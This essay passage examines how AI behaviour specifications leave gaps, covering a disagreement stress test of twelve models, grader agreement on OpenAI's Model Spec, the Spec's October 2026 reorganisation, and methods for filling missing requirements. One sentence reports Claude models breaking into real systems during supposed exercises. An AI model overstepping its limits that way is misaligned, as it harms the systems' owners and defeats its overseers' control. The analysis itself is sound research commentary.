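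Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus rated each answer on each of two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score for a request was the standard deviation of the models' ratings on whichever value gave the larger figure. Zhang and colleagues called disagreement high when this score reached 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 points or more. Of about 300,000 varied requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced significant disagreement across most of the models.

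To see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the requirements, they checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public document of its kind at the time. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote. The table gives the percentage of requests with each result. "Flagged" means the graders found an answer non-compliant or could not tell.

| Requests | All five answers comply | All five flagged |
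|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9 | 5.1 |

The fall in the middle column is unsurprising, because when five answers differ widely, one of them is more likely to break a rule. The last column is more informative. If the document permits any answer, a varied set of five should be more likely to include one. Yet the share of requests where all five answers broke a rule rose from 0.7 per cent where the models disagreed least to 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most. Some of these failures may come from training faults that the five OpenAI models share, so the numbers alone don't prove that the document is at fault.

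OpenAI had told its models both to assume good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, so when a risky request had a possible research use, the graders could fault a model either for refusing or for helping. In another case, a user wanted to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The graders judged all the answers compliant. The models therefore tie on the requirements themselves, so a developer who thinks one answer is better has to add a requirement to the document.

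The graders often disagreed too. Pairs of graders gave the same verdict on about 72 per cent of answers. They flagged 40 per cent of answers on average, so they would have agreed by chance on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.42. A rule about factual accuracy, for example, could be read in two ways. When a science curriculum for home schooling left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request, OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omissions made it inaccurate.

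The figures don't show how often users encounter such gaps, because the researchers designed the requests to force a conflict. Their 150,000 pairs also covered less than 3 per cent of the 5.5 million possible pairs of values.

### The Model Spec after October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on 29 October 2026 that groups its requirements under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company wants to help its models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI want instead of only following instructions literally.

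The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's reasoning that a model that follows instructions only literally wastes its abilities in cases nobody fully anticipated, where people need them most. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise considerations the user may have missed and leave the decision to the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use the person's previously mentioned preference for predictable hours if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

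OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the right style depends on the user. A model's style now depends more on what it infers from context. thezvi considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and objects that the five values often conflict while many of the new examples have obvious answers. If so, the examples give little help with hard cases. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and it is exploring new ways to train them on its values.

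It is harder to show that a model violated "act with care" than "write one haiku", but testers can still turn some of the new examples into matched tests. In one, a user orders chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to mention the allergy to the restaurant. A tester can run the request with and without the confirmation and check that the model asks only when the confirmation is present. In another, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. That remark should not slant the summary, so the tester can remove it and check that the substance stays the same. OpenAI also wants its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. The Claude models that broke into real systems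 during supposed exercises would have failed a test of that requirement.

### Where the missing requirements can come from

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer builds into the training objective (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification includes breaking nothing, while the design specification might be a formula that rewards moving quickly and keeping away from other objects. A test can automatically compare the robot's behaviour with the formula, but someone has to judge whether it meets the ideal.

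Fuller requirements can narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of borderline cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from law, where legislators revise unclear statutes and courts follow conventions for reading them. It proposes refining the rules and telling the models that apply them which of 12 interpretive strategies to use. This should make verdicts more consistent, though not necessarily correct.

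More rules also create more chances of conflict. The 225 clauses that OpenAI tests form 25,200 pairs. Most of these pairs surely never clash, but nobody can check them all in every situation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that rules for interpreting rules also use general terms, so they need interpretation themselves. The rules therefore leave behaviour undetermined where clauses conflict and where it is unclear whether a word applies to a new case.

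Developers can instead learn the requirements from human judgements. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from several hundred comparisons, in which people picked which of two videos looked more like a backflip. Writing a formula for a backflip would have been much harder. People can also judge requirements that are already written down. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and adopted changes based on the disagreements.

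But the judgements are themselves a sample, so several models can fit them equally well and differ elsewhere. In the reward models with a hundred heads, heads trained on the same judgements gave different answers on new ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues for more diverse examples, which would shrink the unfamiliar region without removing it. People also can't reliably judge work they don't understand. And if 60 per cent prefer one answer and 40 per cent the other, asking more people only measures the split more precisely. Somebody still has to decide whether the model should follow the majority or ask each user.

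Inverse reward design, which Rudner and Toner also discuss, makes a system treat its stated objective as evidence about what people want rather than as definitive. Such systems act more cautiously in unfamiliar situations and seek correction. This is a sensible default when waiting is safe, but a driving system that meets something unfamiliar on a motorway may have no safe way to wait, so its designers must still specify which risk it should take.

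The remaining approach is to constrain the model using knowledge of the subject. D'Amour and colleagues suggest using causal diagrams, which show what influences what, to exclude models that rely on the wrong things. They expect this to reduce ordinary accuracy only a little when the problem is underspecification, because the developer is choosing among models that already score well. The kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, as they would expect. On Colored MNIST, however, a constraint against colour would lower the ordinary score, because colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in that data.

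Unlike rules and judgements, a correct constraint also holds on inputs that nobody has examined. But it excludes only what its author thought of. For example, removing the time of day from hospital records leaves the list of blood tests, which also reflects staff routine. And for much of what an assistant does, such as comforting someone after a bereavement, nobody knows the causes well enough to draw a causal diagram.

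Which approach to use therefore depends on what people know about the task. Constraints suit physical and medical problems with well-understood mechanisms. Written rules suit actions that a developer can define and wants to forbid outright. Human judgements suit qualities that people recognise but can't define. A developer can find some of the remaining gaps by running the tied candidates on unlabelled inputs and showing people the cases where the answers differ. If people agree on the right answer, the case becomes a labelled example. If they disagree, or first want to know what the model is for, the developer has found a missing requirement. This search misses any requirement that all the candidates break in the same way.
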